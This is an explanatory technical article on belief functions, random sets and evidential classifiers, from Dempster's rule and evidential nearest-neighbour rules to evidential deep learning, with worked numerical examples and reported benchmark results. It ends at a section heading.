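# Belief functions and random sets in classifiers: assigning probability mass to sets of classes

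## How belief functions over classes represent ignorance

A classifier assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and their last step is usually the softmax function, which turns raw scores into positive numbers, one per class, that sum to 1. Users read these numbers as probabilities. Belief functions generalise probability by assigning weight to sets of classes as well as single classes, so a classifier can put weight on "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. The theory came out of statistics in the 1960s and 1970s and is also called evidence theory or Dempster–Shafer theory. It appeals to machine learning researchers because it can represent ignorance, which a single list of probabilities does badly.

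### Two readings of an even split

A network that receives a photograph may output 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog in two different situations. In the first, its training set held thousands of photographs much like this one, half of them of cats and half of dogs. The 0.5 is then a good estimate of a real frequency, and more photographs would not shift it. In the second, nothing in the training set resembled the photograph, so the network has no evidence to separate the two animals. A few hundred more examples might then move the output to 0.95 for either animal.

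*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data themselves, as in the toss of a coin known to be fair, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, trace much of the epistemic uncertainty in machine learning to training data that are too few or too unrepresentative. The difference matters in practice because more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

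Belief functions represent known even odds and ignorance with different numbers. For known even odds, the degree of belief is 0.5 in cat, 0.5 in dog and 1 in the pair {cat, dog}. For ignorance, it is 0 in cat, 0 in dog and still 1 in the pair, because the animal is certainly one of the two but no evidence favours either.

Probability theory can separate randomness from ignorance by using a distribution over probability vectors. *Plausible reasoning from spatial observations* (2013) says that it cannot, which is true only of a single vector. A Bayesian neural network, for example, keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and sampling from that distribution yields many probability vectors for each input. A wide spread among them indicates ignorance. As Manchingal and colleagues point out, this method requires extra computation for sampling and a prior distribution that somebody has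 to choose even with no relevant information. The vectors are also usually averaged into one at the end, which removes the distinction unless the user keeps the spread.

Laplace's principle of indifference, an older and simpler proposal than belief functions, represents ignorance by equal probabilities. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, objects that the result depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. If the classes are "cat" and "dog", splitting "dog" into "terrier" and "other dog" lowers the probability of "cat" from 1/2 to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about cats. The problem is worse for continuous quantities. If the ratio of wine to water in a glass lies between 1/3 and 3, a uniform distribution over that ratio gives a probability of 5/8 that it is at most 2. A uniform distribution over the ratio of water to wine gives the same event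 a probability of 15/16. Defenders of the principle reply that the choice of possibilities is itself part of what we know, and that we should use the finest division our knowledge allows. Denœux answers that any division can be refined further. The objection has some force for classifiers, because the class list is often chosen for convenience.

### A die with two covered faces

A random variable assigns a single value to each outcome of a chance process, while a *random set* assigns a set of values. Manchingal and colleagues introduce the idea with a fair die that has faces 1 and 2 covered. When a covered face lands on top, an observer can report only "1 or 2". The observation is therefore the set {1, 2} with probability 1/3, and {3}, {4}, {5} or {6} with probability 1/6 each.

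We can divide the 1/3 evenly if we know that the die is fair, but not from the record of observations alone, because a die loaded so that 2 never comes up could have produced the same record.

In general there is a space of chance outcomes with known probabilities, and a mapping Γ that sends each outcome s to a set Γ(s) of possible answers. The weight on a set A is then the probability of all outcomes that map to it:

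m(A) = P(s : Γ(s) = A)

Denœux warns that the name "random set" can mislead, because in most applications there is a single right answer and nobody draws a set at random. Chance instead affects what the evidence means. In his example, there are three murder suspects, Peter, John and Mary, and a short-sighted witness who saw a man. The witness is drunk 20% of the time, in which case the testimony means nothing. Otherwise it means "Peter or John". The set {Peter, John} therefore gets a mass of 0.8, and the full set of suspects gets 0.2. Ordinary probability would require dividing the 0.8 between Peter and John, but the testimony gives no basis for doing so.

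In a classifier, a photograph takes the place of the testimony. It may show four legs and fur clearly enough to rule out birds, but not to decide between cat and dog.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Write Θ for the full list of classes, which the literature calls the *frame of discernment*. Exactly one class in Θ is correct. A *mass function* m gives each subset A of Θ a weight m(A) between 0 and 1, subject to two conditions:

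m(∅) = 0, and Σ m(A) = 1 over all subsets A of Θ

Here ∅ is the empty set. Mass on a set is support for the set as a whole, with no division among its members. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, describes m(A) as the part of someone's belief that supports A without supporting anything more specific, for want of information. A set with positive mass is a *focal set*. (Papers on random-set networks also use the term for any set that has an output in the network, whatever its mass.)

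A small example from Manchingal and colleagues illustrates every definition. It has three classes, c1, c2 and c3, which can stand for cat, dog and horse. The masses are m({c1}) = 0.5, m({c1, c2}) = 0.4 and m({c3}) = 0.1, and every other set has mass zero. Half the mass supports cat alone, and another 0.4 supports "cat or dog" without specifying how to divide it between the two.

The *belief* in a set A is the total mass of all sets contained in A. The *plausibility* of A is the total mass of all sets that overlap A:

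Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅, which equals 1 − Bel(not A)

In *Generalised Evidence Theory*, Denœux (2025) describes Bel(A) as the probability that the evidence supports A, and Pl(A) as the probability that A is consistent with the evidence. Belief never exceeds plausibility. The values for the example are as follows.

| Set A | m(A) | Bel(A) | Pl(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
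| {c1} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| {c2} | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| {c3} | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| {c1, c2} | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| {c1, c3} | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| {c2, c3} | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Θ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Classes c2 and c3 both look unlikely, but in different ways. The interval for c3 is [0.1, 0.1], which has zero width because no larger set containing c3 has any mass. The interval for c2 is [0, 0.4] because the set {c2} has no mass, but larger sets containing c2 have a total mass of 0.4.

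The mass on the full list, m(Θ), is called the *ignorance mass*, or vacuity in some papers, and means that the correct class could be any class on the list. In the example it is zero, because the ignorance concerns only c1 and c2. Moving the 0.4 from {c1, c2} to Θ leaves the intervals for c1 and c2 unchanged and widens the interval for c3 from [0.1, 0.1] to [0.1, 0.5]. If m(Θ) = 1, every single class has belief 0 and plausibility 1. Even this case assumes that the correct class is on the list. An input from a class outside Θ breaks that assumption, so ignorance mass has no literal meaning for it. Smets drops the condition m(∅) = 0 in his version of the theory. One reason he gives is that mass on the empty set can represent the possibility that the truth lies outside the list.

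He also argues briefly that m(Θ) = 1 is the only proper way to express total ignorance. Three slips of paper, A, B and C, each carry a proposition that you have not read, and exactly one is true. By symmetry, your belief in each slip is the same, α. You also have no more reason to believe C than to believe "A or B", so your belief in "A or B" should be α as well. But belief in a pair is at least the sum of the beliefs in its two members, so α ≥ 2α, and α must be 0. No probability distribution can satisfy both conditions, since it would need α = 1/3 and α = 2α at once. A critic can reject the second step and insist that "A or B" deserves more belief than C. The argument is therefore persuasive mainly to those who already take belief to mean support by evidence.

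Belief is not additive. In the example, Bel({c1, c2}) is 0.9 while the beliefs in c1 and c2 add up to 0.5, and the difference of 0.4 is the mass on the pair. Whether to give up additivity is contested. The best-known argument for keeping it is Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few conditions on any reasonable measure of credibility. One condition is that the credibility of a statement determines the credibility of its denial. Denœux finds this doubtful if credibility means support, because a lack of evidence for "the animal is a cat" leaves open whether there is evidence that it is something else. Cox also assumes that a single number can express credibility, which is the point in dispute.

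### Getting the masses back

Belief values and masses carry the same information. The calculation that recovers masses from beliefs is *Möbius inversion*, an alternating sum over subsets:

m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A∖B| Bel(B) over all B ⊆ A

The exponent |A∖B| counts the members of A that are missing from B. For the pair {c1, c2}, the formula gives 0.9 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.4. For Θ, it gives 1 − (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) + (0.5 + 0 + 0.1) = 0. Both match the masses above. The sum runs over every subset of A, so recovering m(Θ) requires the belief values of all subsets of Θ, which together form its *power set*.

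Not every table of numbers between 0 and 1 survives this calculation. Set Bel({c1}) = 0.5, Bel({c2}) = 0.5 and Bel({c1, c2}) = 0.6, and the mass on the pair comes out at −0.4. To rule this out, belief values have to satisfy

Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A ∩ B)

together with the corresponding inequalities for three sets, four sets and so on. Shafer proved that a function with Bel(∅) = 0 and Bel(Θ) = 1 comes from some mass function exactly when all these inequalities hold. A network that outputs belief values directly has no automatic protection against breaking them.

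In ordinary probability, all the mass is on single classes, so Bel(A) = Pl(A) for every A and each interval [Bel(A), Pl(A)] is a single point. A softmax output is thus a belief function with no mass on larger sets. At the other extreme, a mass function with a single focal set A means only that the answer is in A. Belief functions include both of these cases and those between them.

### From masses to probabilities

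The bounds also pick out a collection of ordinary probability vectors. The *credal set* of a belief function contains every probability distribution P that respects them:

Bel(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Pl(A) for every subset A of Θ

Every member of the credal set comes from dividing the mass on each focal set among its classes in some proportion. In the example, only the 0.4 on {c1, c2} can be divided in more than one way. Giving all of it to c1 produces the vector (0.9, 0, 0.1), giving all of it to c2 produces (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the credal set is the line segment between them. With total ignorance, the credal set contains every probability vector. The *credal width*, the upper minus the lower probability of the predicted class, is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 here, and the random-set network papers use it to measure ignorance.

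A decision often calls for a single probability vector. The *pignistic probability* supplies one by dividing each set's mass equally among its members:

BetP(c) = Σ m(A) / |A| over all A that contain c

In the example, c1 gets 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7, c2 gets 0.4/2 = 0.2 and c3 gets 0.1, which is the midpoint of the line. Manchingal and colleagues call the pignistic probability the centre of mass of the credal set. Each ordering of the classes yields a corner of that set if each focal set's whole mass goes to whichever of its members comes first. Across all orderings, every member of a focal set comes first equally often, so the average of these corners, with repeats counted, divides each mass equally among the members, as the pignistic probability does.

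Equal division applies the principle of indifference again, but Smets accepts it only for deciding how to act. He separates a credal level, where a person holds beliefs (from the Latin *credo*, "I believe"), from a pignistic level, where the person has to bet (from *pignus*, a wager). The pignistic vector belongs to the second level, and Smets denies that it represents anyone's beliefs.

The pignistic transformation also cannot be reversed. An ordinary probability vector of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 represents no ignorance, yet it has the same pignistic probabilities as the example. In the cat-and-dog case, known even odds and complete ignorance both give 0.5 and 0.5, so keeping only the pignistic vector brings back the ambiguity that motivated the theory.

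### The number of sets

A list of N classes has 2^N subsets, including the empty set. Three classes give 8 subsets, ten give 1,024, and a hundred give about 10^30. A probability vector over ten classes has 9 free numbers, because the tenth follows from the sum. A mass function over the same classes has 1,022 if the empty set gets no mass. For a hundred classes, the full table is too large to store or learn from data, so every practical classifier of this kind restricts which sets can have mass.

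### Origins, and what the numbers mean

In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, Dempster (1967) used a mapping like Γ above to convert probabilities on one space into upper and lower probabilities on another. He wanted to make statistical inferences without prior probabilities, a problem he took over from the statistician R. A. Fisher. He also gave a rule for combining independent sources of information.

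Glenn Shafer began studying Dempster's articles in the summer of 1971. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that he planned to keep the word "probability" for objective chances and build a separate calculus of belief for everything else. He renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief", gave axioms for them in a 1973 dissertation, and published the version for finite lists in 1976 as *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Two years later, Nguyen's *On Random Sets and Belief Functions* connected Shafer's axioms to the mathematics of random sets. Philippe Smets developed his transferable belief model through the 1980s and 1990s to justify belief functions without relying on probability. He disliked the label "Dempster–Shafer theory" because he thought it lumped together models with different meanings.

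Those models differ mainly in what Bel(A) = 0.5 means. On one reading, 0.5 is a lower bound on the true but unknown probability of A. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) uses this vocabulary when it calls belief a lower probability and plausibility an upper one. On the other reading, which Shafer and Smets hold, 0.5 measures how strongly the evidence supports A, and there need not be an unknown probability behind it. Shafer accepts that one can build a theory of probability bounds, but says that it is a different theory. In his own theory, a person judges the strength of evidence by comparing it with a coded message whose meaning depends on which code was drawn at random, with known chances. In the theory of probability bounds, the standard of comparison is a set of candidate probability distributions. Denœux likewise treats the credal set as a formal construction with no particular interpretation.

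The two theories also differ slightly in their mathematics. Every belief function is the lower bound of some set of probabilities, but some sets of probabilities have lower bounds that are not belief functions. Denœux repeats a standard example with two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. "Heads first" and "heads second" each have lower probability 1/2. "Heads both times" has lower probability 0, because the second toss might always be the opposite of the first. The inequality above would then require a value of at least 1 for "heads at least once", but the actual lower bound is 1/2, because the second toss might always match the first.

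The models differ more when new information arrives, which is where Smets locates the real differences between them. If c1 turns out to be impossible in the three-class example, the transferable belief model moves each mass to whatever is left of its set, and this transfer gives the model its name. The 0.4 on {c1, c2} moves to c2, the 0.1 stays on c3, and the 0.5 on c1 has no remaining class to move to. Rescaling the remainder, as Shafer does and Smets does not, gives exactly 0.8 for c2 and 0.2 for c3. The credal set can instead be treated as a collection of candidate probabilities, each updated by the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The candidate (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) then gives 0.8 for c2, and the candidate (0.9, 0, 0.1) gives 0. The candidates between them give the values in between, so the probability of c2 can be anything from 0 to 0.8, whereas Shafer's rescaling fixes it at 0.8.

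The interpretation of belief and plausibility determines what counts as an error in a classifier. If they are bounds on an unknown probability, then among many inputs with the interval [0.5, 0.9] for cat, between 50% and 90% should be cats, which can be checked on a test set. If belief is a degree of support, the definition implies no such frequency, and the values have to be judged by the quality of the decisions they lead to.

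## Classifiers that combine evidence from stored examples

The oldest belief-function classifiers get their masses from stored labelled examples. The classifier treats each example as a separate piece of evidence about a new input and combines these pieces using Dempster's rule for independent sources.

### Dempster's rule

Suppose two sources report on the class of an animal. The first supports class a, with m1({a}) = 0.6 and m1(Θ) = 0.4. The second supports class b, with m2({b}) = 0.7 and m2(Θ) = 0.3. The first source is reliable with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.7, and an unreliable source gives no information about the class.

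Dempster's rule pairs every focal set of one source with every focal set of the other, multiplies the two masses in each pair, and assigns the product to the intersection of the two sets.

| | m2({b}) = 0.7 | m2(Θ) = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| m1({a}) = 0.6 | ∅: 0.42 | {a}: 0.18 |
| m1(Θ) = 0.4 | {b}: 0.28 | Θ: 0.12 |

The 0.42 lands on the empty set because no animal belongs to both classes. This is the *conflict mass*, κ. The rule discards it and divides the other products by 1 − κ = 0.58, which leaves about 0.31 on {a}, 0.48 on {b} and 0.21 on Θ. In general, for every non-empty set A,

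(m1 ⊕ m2)(A) = 1/(1 − κ) × Σ m1(B) m2(C) over all B, C with B ∩ C = A

κ = Σ m1(B) m2(C) over all B, C with B ∩ C = ∅

The division is ordinary conditioning. Only one class is correct, so the two sources cannot both be reliable, and ruling out that combination leaves the relative odds of the other three unchanged. Denœux describes the rule as intersecting two independent random sets and conditioning on the intersection being non-empty.

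Combining sources that agree increases the mass on the class they support. If the second source had also supported a, the mass on {a} would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, with no conflict. The order of combination doesn't affect the result, and neither does adding a source with all its mass on Θ. The rule is undefined if κ = 1, and several authors have proposed other rules for sources in strong conflict.

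Multiplying the masses is correct only if one source's reliability does not depend on the other's. If the second source just repeats the first, combining 0.6 with 0.6 gives 0.84, although the repetition adds no evidence. This is a concern in machine learning because classifiers trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Al-Ani and Deriche (2002) discuss this problem in *A New Technique for Combining Multiple Classifiers*, where they combine the outputs of several classifiers by Dempster's rule. They argue that the mass functions must be independent but that the information behind them need not be. This leaves open how to check that the mass functions are independent. Their method also trains the masses to minimise the error of the combined output, which may compensate for some of the double counting.

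### Neighbours as evidence

The k-nearest-neighbour rule classifies an input by finding the k most similar training examples and taking a majority vote among their labels. Denœux (1995), in *A k-Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory*, objected that the vote is the same whether the neighbours are close or remote. Dudani had earlier weighted neighbours by relative distance, but his method always gave the nearest one a weight of 1, however far away it was. Denœux thought this a serious drawback when the training set may lack some classes, as in medical diagnosis or the recognition of military targets.

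In his rule, a neighbour of class c at distance d from the input contributes the mass function

m({c}) = α exp(−γ d²), m(Θ) = 1 − α exp(−γ d²)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that caps the influence of any one neighbour, and γ is a positive number, usually set separately for each class, that controls how fast the influence fades with distance. Dempster's rule then combines the k mass functions. The 2019 survey *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* calls this method the first "evidential classifier".

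Suppose α = 0.9 and γ = 1, and the three nearest neighbours are a cat at distance 0.5, another cat at distance 1 and a dog at distance 1. They give masses of 0.70, 0.33 and 0.33 to their own classes. Combining these puts 0.73 on cat, 0.09 on dog and 0.18 on Θ. If all three neighbours were instead at distance 3, each would give its class only 0.0001, and the ignorance mass on Θ would be 0.9997. A majority vote would return "cat" by two to one in both cases.

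As the distances grow, the mass on Θ approaches 1 for any number of neighbours and any mix of labels. Before the division by 1 − κ, this mass is the product of the masses that the individual neighbours assign to Θ. Each of those masses approaches 1, so their product does too, and the division cannot lower it.

If a stored cat and a stored dog both coincide with the input, each contributes a mass of 0.9 to its own class, and combining them gives 0.47 on cat, 0.47 on dog and 0.05 on Θ. The rule therefore distinguishes an even split among nearby examples from an absence of nearby examples.

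The independence assumption affects the result more than it may seem to. If fifty neighbours of one class each contribute a mass of only 0.1, combining them leaves 0.9^50, or about 0.005, on Θ. That much confidence may be right if the neighbours show separate animals, but it is far too high if they are frames from one video.

In 1995, Denœux set α and γ by rules of thumb and reported lower error rates than those of other nearest-neighbour rules. Zouhal and Denœux later learned the γ values from data by minimising the squared difference between the pignistic probabilities and the true labels. In the original rule, the distance-dependent coefficient is the degree of belief that a neighbour of a given class is reliable. *A New Evidential K-Nearest Neighbor Rule based on Contextual Discounting* (Denœux, Kanjanatarakul and Sriboonchitta, 2019) redefines it as the degree of belief that a neighbour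 is reliable if the input belongs to a given class.

The change lets the rule put mass on any non-empty set of classes, rather than only on single classes and Θ. Denœux and colleagues give the example of a sensor that is fully reliable for helicopters and rockets but only 0.6 reliable for airplanes. When the sensor reports a rocket, 40% of the mass moves to "airplane or rocket", because the target may be an airplane that the sensor has mistaken for a rocket.

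### Prototypes in place of neighbours

A nearest-neighbour rule has to store the whole training set and search it for every new input. In 2000 Denœux replaced the training examples with a small number of *prototypes*, which are points in the same space whose positions the training procedure learns. A prototype need not belong to one class. It has a degree of membership h_k in each class k, and these degrees sum to 1. A prototype at distance d from the input contributes

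s = α exp(−(η d)²), m({c_k}) = h_k s, m(Θ) = 1 − s

and Dempster's rule combines the contributions as before. The calculation fits into a neural network, with one layer for the values of s, one for the masses and one for the combination.

With r prototypes, p features and N classes, the classifier has r × p coordinates, r × N membership degrees, and one α and one η for each prototype. Denœux (2019), in *Classification and clustering*, trains these parameters by minimising the squared difference between the plausibility of each class and its label (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). He adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the α values. A prototype whose α falls to zero puts all its mass on Θ, so it has no effect on the combination.

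This loss function penalizes ignorance on the training data. The plausibility of a wrong class includes the ignorance mass m(Θ), so the loss can reach its minimum only if m(Θ) is zero. No training example has ignorance as its target, so the network's ignorance mass for unfamiliar inputs comes from the exponential in the formula, which makes every prototype's influence fade with distance.

Training also depends on where the prototypes start. The gradient that moves a prototype contains the factor s, which is nearly zero when the prototype is far from the example, so a prototype that starts far from all the data hardly moves. The network can also have many parameters. In *Introduction to the evclass package*, a guide to his software, Denœux (2023) fits seven prototypes to 89 glass samples with nine measurements each and four classes. This network has 105 parameters, more than the number of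 samples. Without the penalty, it misclassified 29 of 96 test samples.

### A prototype layer on convolutional features

Distances between raw images mean little, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes almost every number in it. Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, therefore measured distances between features computed by a deep network. They replaced the final softmax layer of a convolutional network with a prototype layer. A last layer used utilities to turn the resulting masses into decisions, which could be sets of classes. They trained all the layers together by gradient descent, so the features and the prototypes adapted to each other.

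The experiments used small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), recordings of ten kinds of city noise (UrbanSound 8K) and sentences labelled with one of ten relations between two words (SemEval-2010 Task 8). For each data set, the team tested three feature extractors, each followed by either the usual softmax output or the new layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the classifier had to name a single class.

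| Data and feature extractor | Softmax | Prototype layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NIN | 89.59 | 89.78 |
| CIFAR-10, FitNet-4 | 93.53 | 93.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 | 99.21 | 99.08 |
| UrbanSound 8K, best of three | 72.10 | 73.02 |
| SemEval-2010 Task 8, best of three | 83.70 | 84.36 |

On CIFAR-10, adding the prototype layer changed the number of correctly classified images by 8 to 19 out of 10,000. Accuracy rose slightly with two of the extractors and fell slightly with the strongest one. All three differences have p-values just under 0.05. The improvements on sounds and sentences are larger, at roughly one percentage point. These results suggest that adding the layer causes almost no loss of accuracy.

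Assigning an input to the whole class set was meant mainly for unfamiliar inputs. Tong and colleagues tested this by giving networks trained on CIFAR-10 images from outside its ten classes, taken from CIFAR-100 (more photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). With a moderate to high tolerance for imprecise answers, the evidential networks assigned many of these images to the whole class set, but only a few images from the known classes. Softmax networks using the same decision rule did not assign many of the unfamiliar images to the whole set. When the settings favoured precise answers, neither kind of network did well. The comparison left out methods designed specifically to detect unfamiliar inputs, so it shows an advantage only over plain softmax.

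The evidential networks rejected more digits than photographs. This fits how they work, because they measure distances between features. Training shapes those features to separate the known classes and may discard information that would show an input is new. A photograph of an unknown animal can therefore have features close to the "dog" prototypes, in which case the network assigns little mass to ignorance.

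### Hidden masses in ordinary networks

Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, proved that an ordinary softmax classifier performs a calculation equivalent to Dempster's rule. The simplest case is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability for one of two classes, c1 and c2.

The proof uses a different scale for support. If a source puts mass s on a set and the rest on Θ, its *weight of evidence* is w = −ln(1 − s). When two sources support the same set, Dempster's rule multiplies the masses they leave on Θ, so their weights of evidence add up, just as the last layer of a network adds up its weighted inputs.

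Let feature number j have the value φ_j, and define

w_j = β_j φ_j + α_j

where β_j is the coefficient that logistic regression learns and α_j is a share of its constant term β_0. If w_j is positive, the feature supports c1 with weight w_j. If it is negative, the feature supports c2 with weight −w_j. Write w⁺ for the total weight in favour of c1 and w⁻ for the total in favour of c2. Dempster's rule then gives plausibilities in the proportion

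Pl({c1}) : Pl({c2}) = exp(−w⁻) : exp(−w⁺)

which makes sense, since c1 is implausible only to the extent that there is evidence for c2. Dividing by the sum of the two plausibilities gives

p(c1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w⁺ − w⁻)))

The difference w⁺ − w⁻ is the sum of all the w_j, which equals the weighted sum of features plus β_0. The expression is therefore exactly the output of logistic regression.

If a and b are the only classes, the two sources from the start of this section can serve as a check. Their weights of evidence are 0.92 for a and 1.20 for b, and logistic regression with a score of −0.29 gives a probability of 0.43 for a. After combination, the plausibilities are 0.52 for a and 0.69 for b, and normalizing them gives the same probability for a, 0.52/(0.52 + 0.69) = 0.43. The pignistic probability of a differs slightly (0.41) because it divides the mass on Θ equally between the classes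 instead of rescaling the plausibilities.

Logistic regression's output depends only on the difference between w⁺ and w⁻, not on their overall size. If both are 0, all the mass is on Θ. If both are 5, the masses are 0.498 on each class and 0.003 on Θ. The output is 0.5 in both cases, but the hidden masses distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

With more than two classes, each feature supports either a class or its complement, and the normalised plausibilities equal the softmax output. Evidence against one class puts mass on the set of all the others, so the hidden mass function can assign mass to any non-empty set of classes. A full table of masses is therefore impractical when there are many classes.

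Denœux applied the idea to South African medical records, predicting heart attacks from age and LDL cholesterol. In the fitted model, an age above about 50 and an LDL level above about 6.9 are each evidence for a heart attack. A patient near both thresholds has a high ignorance mass, whereas the evidence for a young patient with high cholesterol conflicts. The model gives both patients a probability near 0.5, but a doctor might want another test for the first and a closer look at the second.

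Denœux also let the classifier withhold a decision when the belief–plausibility intervals of the two classes overlapped. The error rate fell from 31.4% to 12.0%, with 42.2% of patients left undecided. Guessing at random for the undecided patients would have raised it to 33.1%, so the model could do little better than chance on them. But he does not compare this with the simpler policy of withholding decisions when the probability is near 0.5, which might do as well.

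### How far the hidden masses depend on a choice

Training requires the α_j to sum to β_0 but does not fix their individual values. Different choices change the hidden masses but not the output probabilities. Suppose there are two features, β_0 = 0, and an input for which φ_1 and φ_2 are both 0. With α_1 = α_2 = 0, both weights of evidence are zero and the ignorance mass is 1. With α_1 = 5 and α_2 = −5, there is strong evidence for each class and the ignorance mass is close to 0. The training data do not favour either choice. With more than two classes, the β coefficients are not unique either, because adding the same amount to every class's coefficient for a feature does not change the softmax output.

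Denœux resolves this with a *least commitment principle*, choosing the least informative mass function that fits. In practice he minimises the sum of the squared weights of evidence over the training set, and he says he uses squares because they make the calculation easy. When every feature has a mean of zero, the solution for two classes is to divide β_0 equally among the α_j. The choice is reasonable, and it gives a new interpretation to weight decay, the common practice of penalising large coefficients during training. But it is still a convention, so a statement such as "this input lacks evidence" partly reflects that choice.

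The convention also makes ignorance highest where the features are close to their averages. The hidden ignorance mass shrinks as the total weight of evidence grows, and in a linear model that weight keeps growing as the input moves away from the data. An input far outside the training range can therefore have almost no ignorance mass, whereas methods based on neighbours and prototypes would give it a large one.

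Large numbers of features have a similar effect. Denœux's software guide includes an example of logistic regression on radar data with 33 features. For the five inputs whose results are printed, the ignorance mass is below 0.000004, so the hidden masses hardly differ from the ordinary probabilities. The printed values also imply a conflict mass above 0.999 for each input. The independence assumption contributes to these extreme values, because Dempster's rule treats the 33 related measurements as independent pieces of evidence.

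A later design combines the two approaches by applying the weight-of-evidence calculation to features that decrease with distance from a prototype. It can put mass on every non-empty set of classes. On the glass data it misclassified 28 of the 96 test samples, one fewer than the older prototype network. Huang and colleagues used it in 2022 to outline lymphomas in three-dimensional scans. *Belief Functions and Machine Learning*, the list of conference papers from Denœux's laboratory (UMR CNRS 7253), includes a 2024 extension by Pichon and colleagues that allows for dependence between the evidence for a class and the evidence against it. Of the list's three papers from 2026, two are about combining random fuzzy sets, a generalisation of random sets, and the third is about measuring conflict; none introduces another classifier of this kind.

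## Networks that assign mass to single classes and to the whole class set

The smallest design that can represent ignorance over K classes has K + 1 focal sets, which are each single class and the whole set Θ. Mass functions of this form are called *quasi-Bayesian*. Ten classes require 11 masses, compared with 1,023 if every non-empty set of classes can have mass. The original nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers already used this form, but they computed the mass on Θ from distances to stored points. Evidential deep learning, introduced in 2018, computes it from the output layer of an ordinary network.

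### Evidence as a count

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax function with one that cannot return a negative number. The network's output for class i is then an amount of evidence e_i ≥ 0. With E for the total evidence, the masses are

m({c_i}) = e_i / (E + W), m(Θ) = W / (E + W)

The constant W, called the prior weight, is the value of E at which half the mass is on Θ. Sensoy and colleagues set W = K.

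The same numbers define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over probability vectors. It has one parameter α_i per class, and its density at a vector p is proportional to the product of the terms p_i^(α_i − 1). If every parameter is 1, the density is the same for all vectors. Larger parameters concentrate it around one vector. Sensoy and colleagues set α_i = e_i + 1, so the evidence for each class works like a count of observations added to a starting value of 1.

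In their example, a network with ten classes assigns 40 units of evidence to the first class and none to the others. E + W is 40 + 10 = 50, which gives a mass of 0.8 on the first class and 0.2 on Θ. The Dirichlet parameters are 41 for the first class and 1 for each of the rest. The Dirichlet mean gives the first class a probability of 41/50 = 0.82, which is also its pignistic probability, 0.8 + 0.2/10. The two probabilities are always equal when W = K, because (e_i + 1)/(E + K) = m({c_i}) + m(Θ)/K.

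The conversion also works in reverse, from masses to a Dirichlet distribution, as long as m(Θ) is not zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) traces this one-to-one match to subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's calculus of opinions. An opinion consists of the class masses, the ignorance mass and a set of base rates, which determine how to divide the ignorance mass to get a single probability vector.

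Mass assignments and Dirichlet distributions correspond one-to-one here, but the two readings are not equivalent. In the example, the belief–plausibility interval for the first class is [0.8, 1]. If these were bounds on the class's probability, it could not be below 0.8. But the matching Dirichlet distribution puts about a third of its weight on probability vectors that give the class less than 0.8. A user therefore has to decide whether to read the output as a degree of support or as a distribution over probabilities.

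On either reading, the design distinguishes an even split between cat and dog that is based on evidence for both from one that reflects a lack of evidence. With only these two classes and W = 2, evidence of 50 for each puts a mass of 0.49 on each class and 0.02 on Θ. With no evidence, all the mass is on Θ.

### Training and first results

Sensoy and colleagues trained the network on ordinary labels by minimising the expected squared error between the label and a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. For one example this equals

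Σ (y_i − p̂_i)² + p̂_i (1 − p̂_i) / (E + K + 1)

where y_i is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and p̂_i is the expected probability. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises a wide spread. The team tried two loss functions based on logarithms as well, but these produced excessively high belief masses.

The training loss includes a penalty on misleading evidence. It removes the evidence for the true class, then measures how far the remaining Dirichlet distribution is from the uniform one. The weight of the penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, to keep the network from converging early to zero evidence for examples it could still learn to classify. The penalty was meant to shrink evidence to zero wherever the network could not classify correctly, but critics have since disputed that losses of this kind can train a network to estimate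 its epistemic uncertainty.

In one demonstration, the team slowly rotated a handwritten 1. An ordinary softmax network classified it with high probability as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential network's ignorance mass rose sharply after about 50 degrees. On the standard test digits, the evidential network's accuracy was 99.3%, against 99.4% for softmax. On five classes of CIFAR-10, it reached 83%, against 76% for softmax and 84% for the best alternatives.

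The evidential network also gave less confident predictions than its rivals on letters, after training only on digits, and on the five CIFAR-10 classes left out of training. Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty in these comparisons by the *entropy* of the expected probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. They chose entropy to make the comparison fair, because the rival methods have no ignorance mass. The results therefore support the training method more directly than they support m(Θ) as a measure of uncertainty.

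### "Any class", but not "cat or dog"

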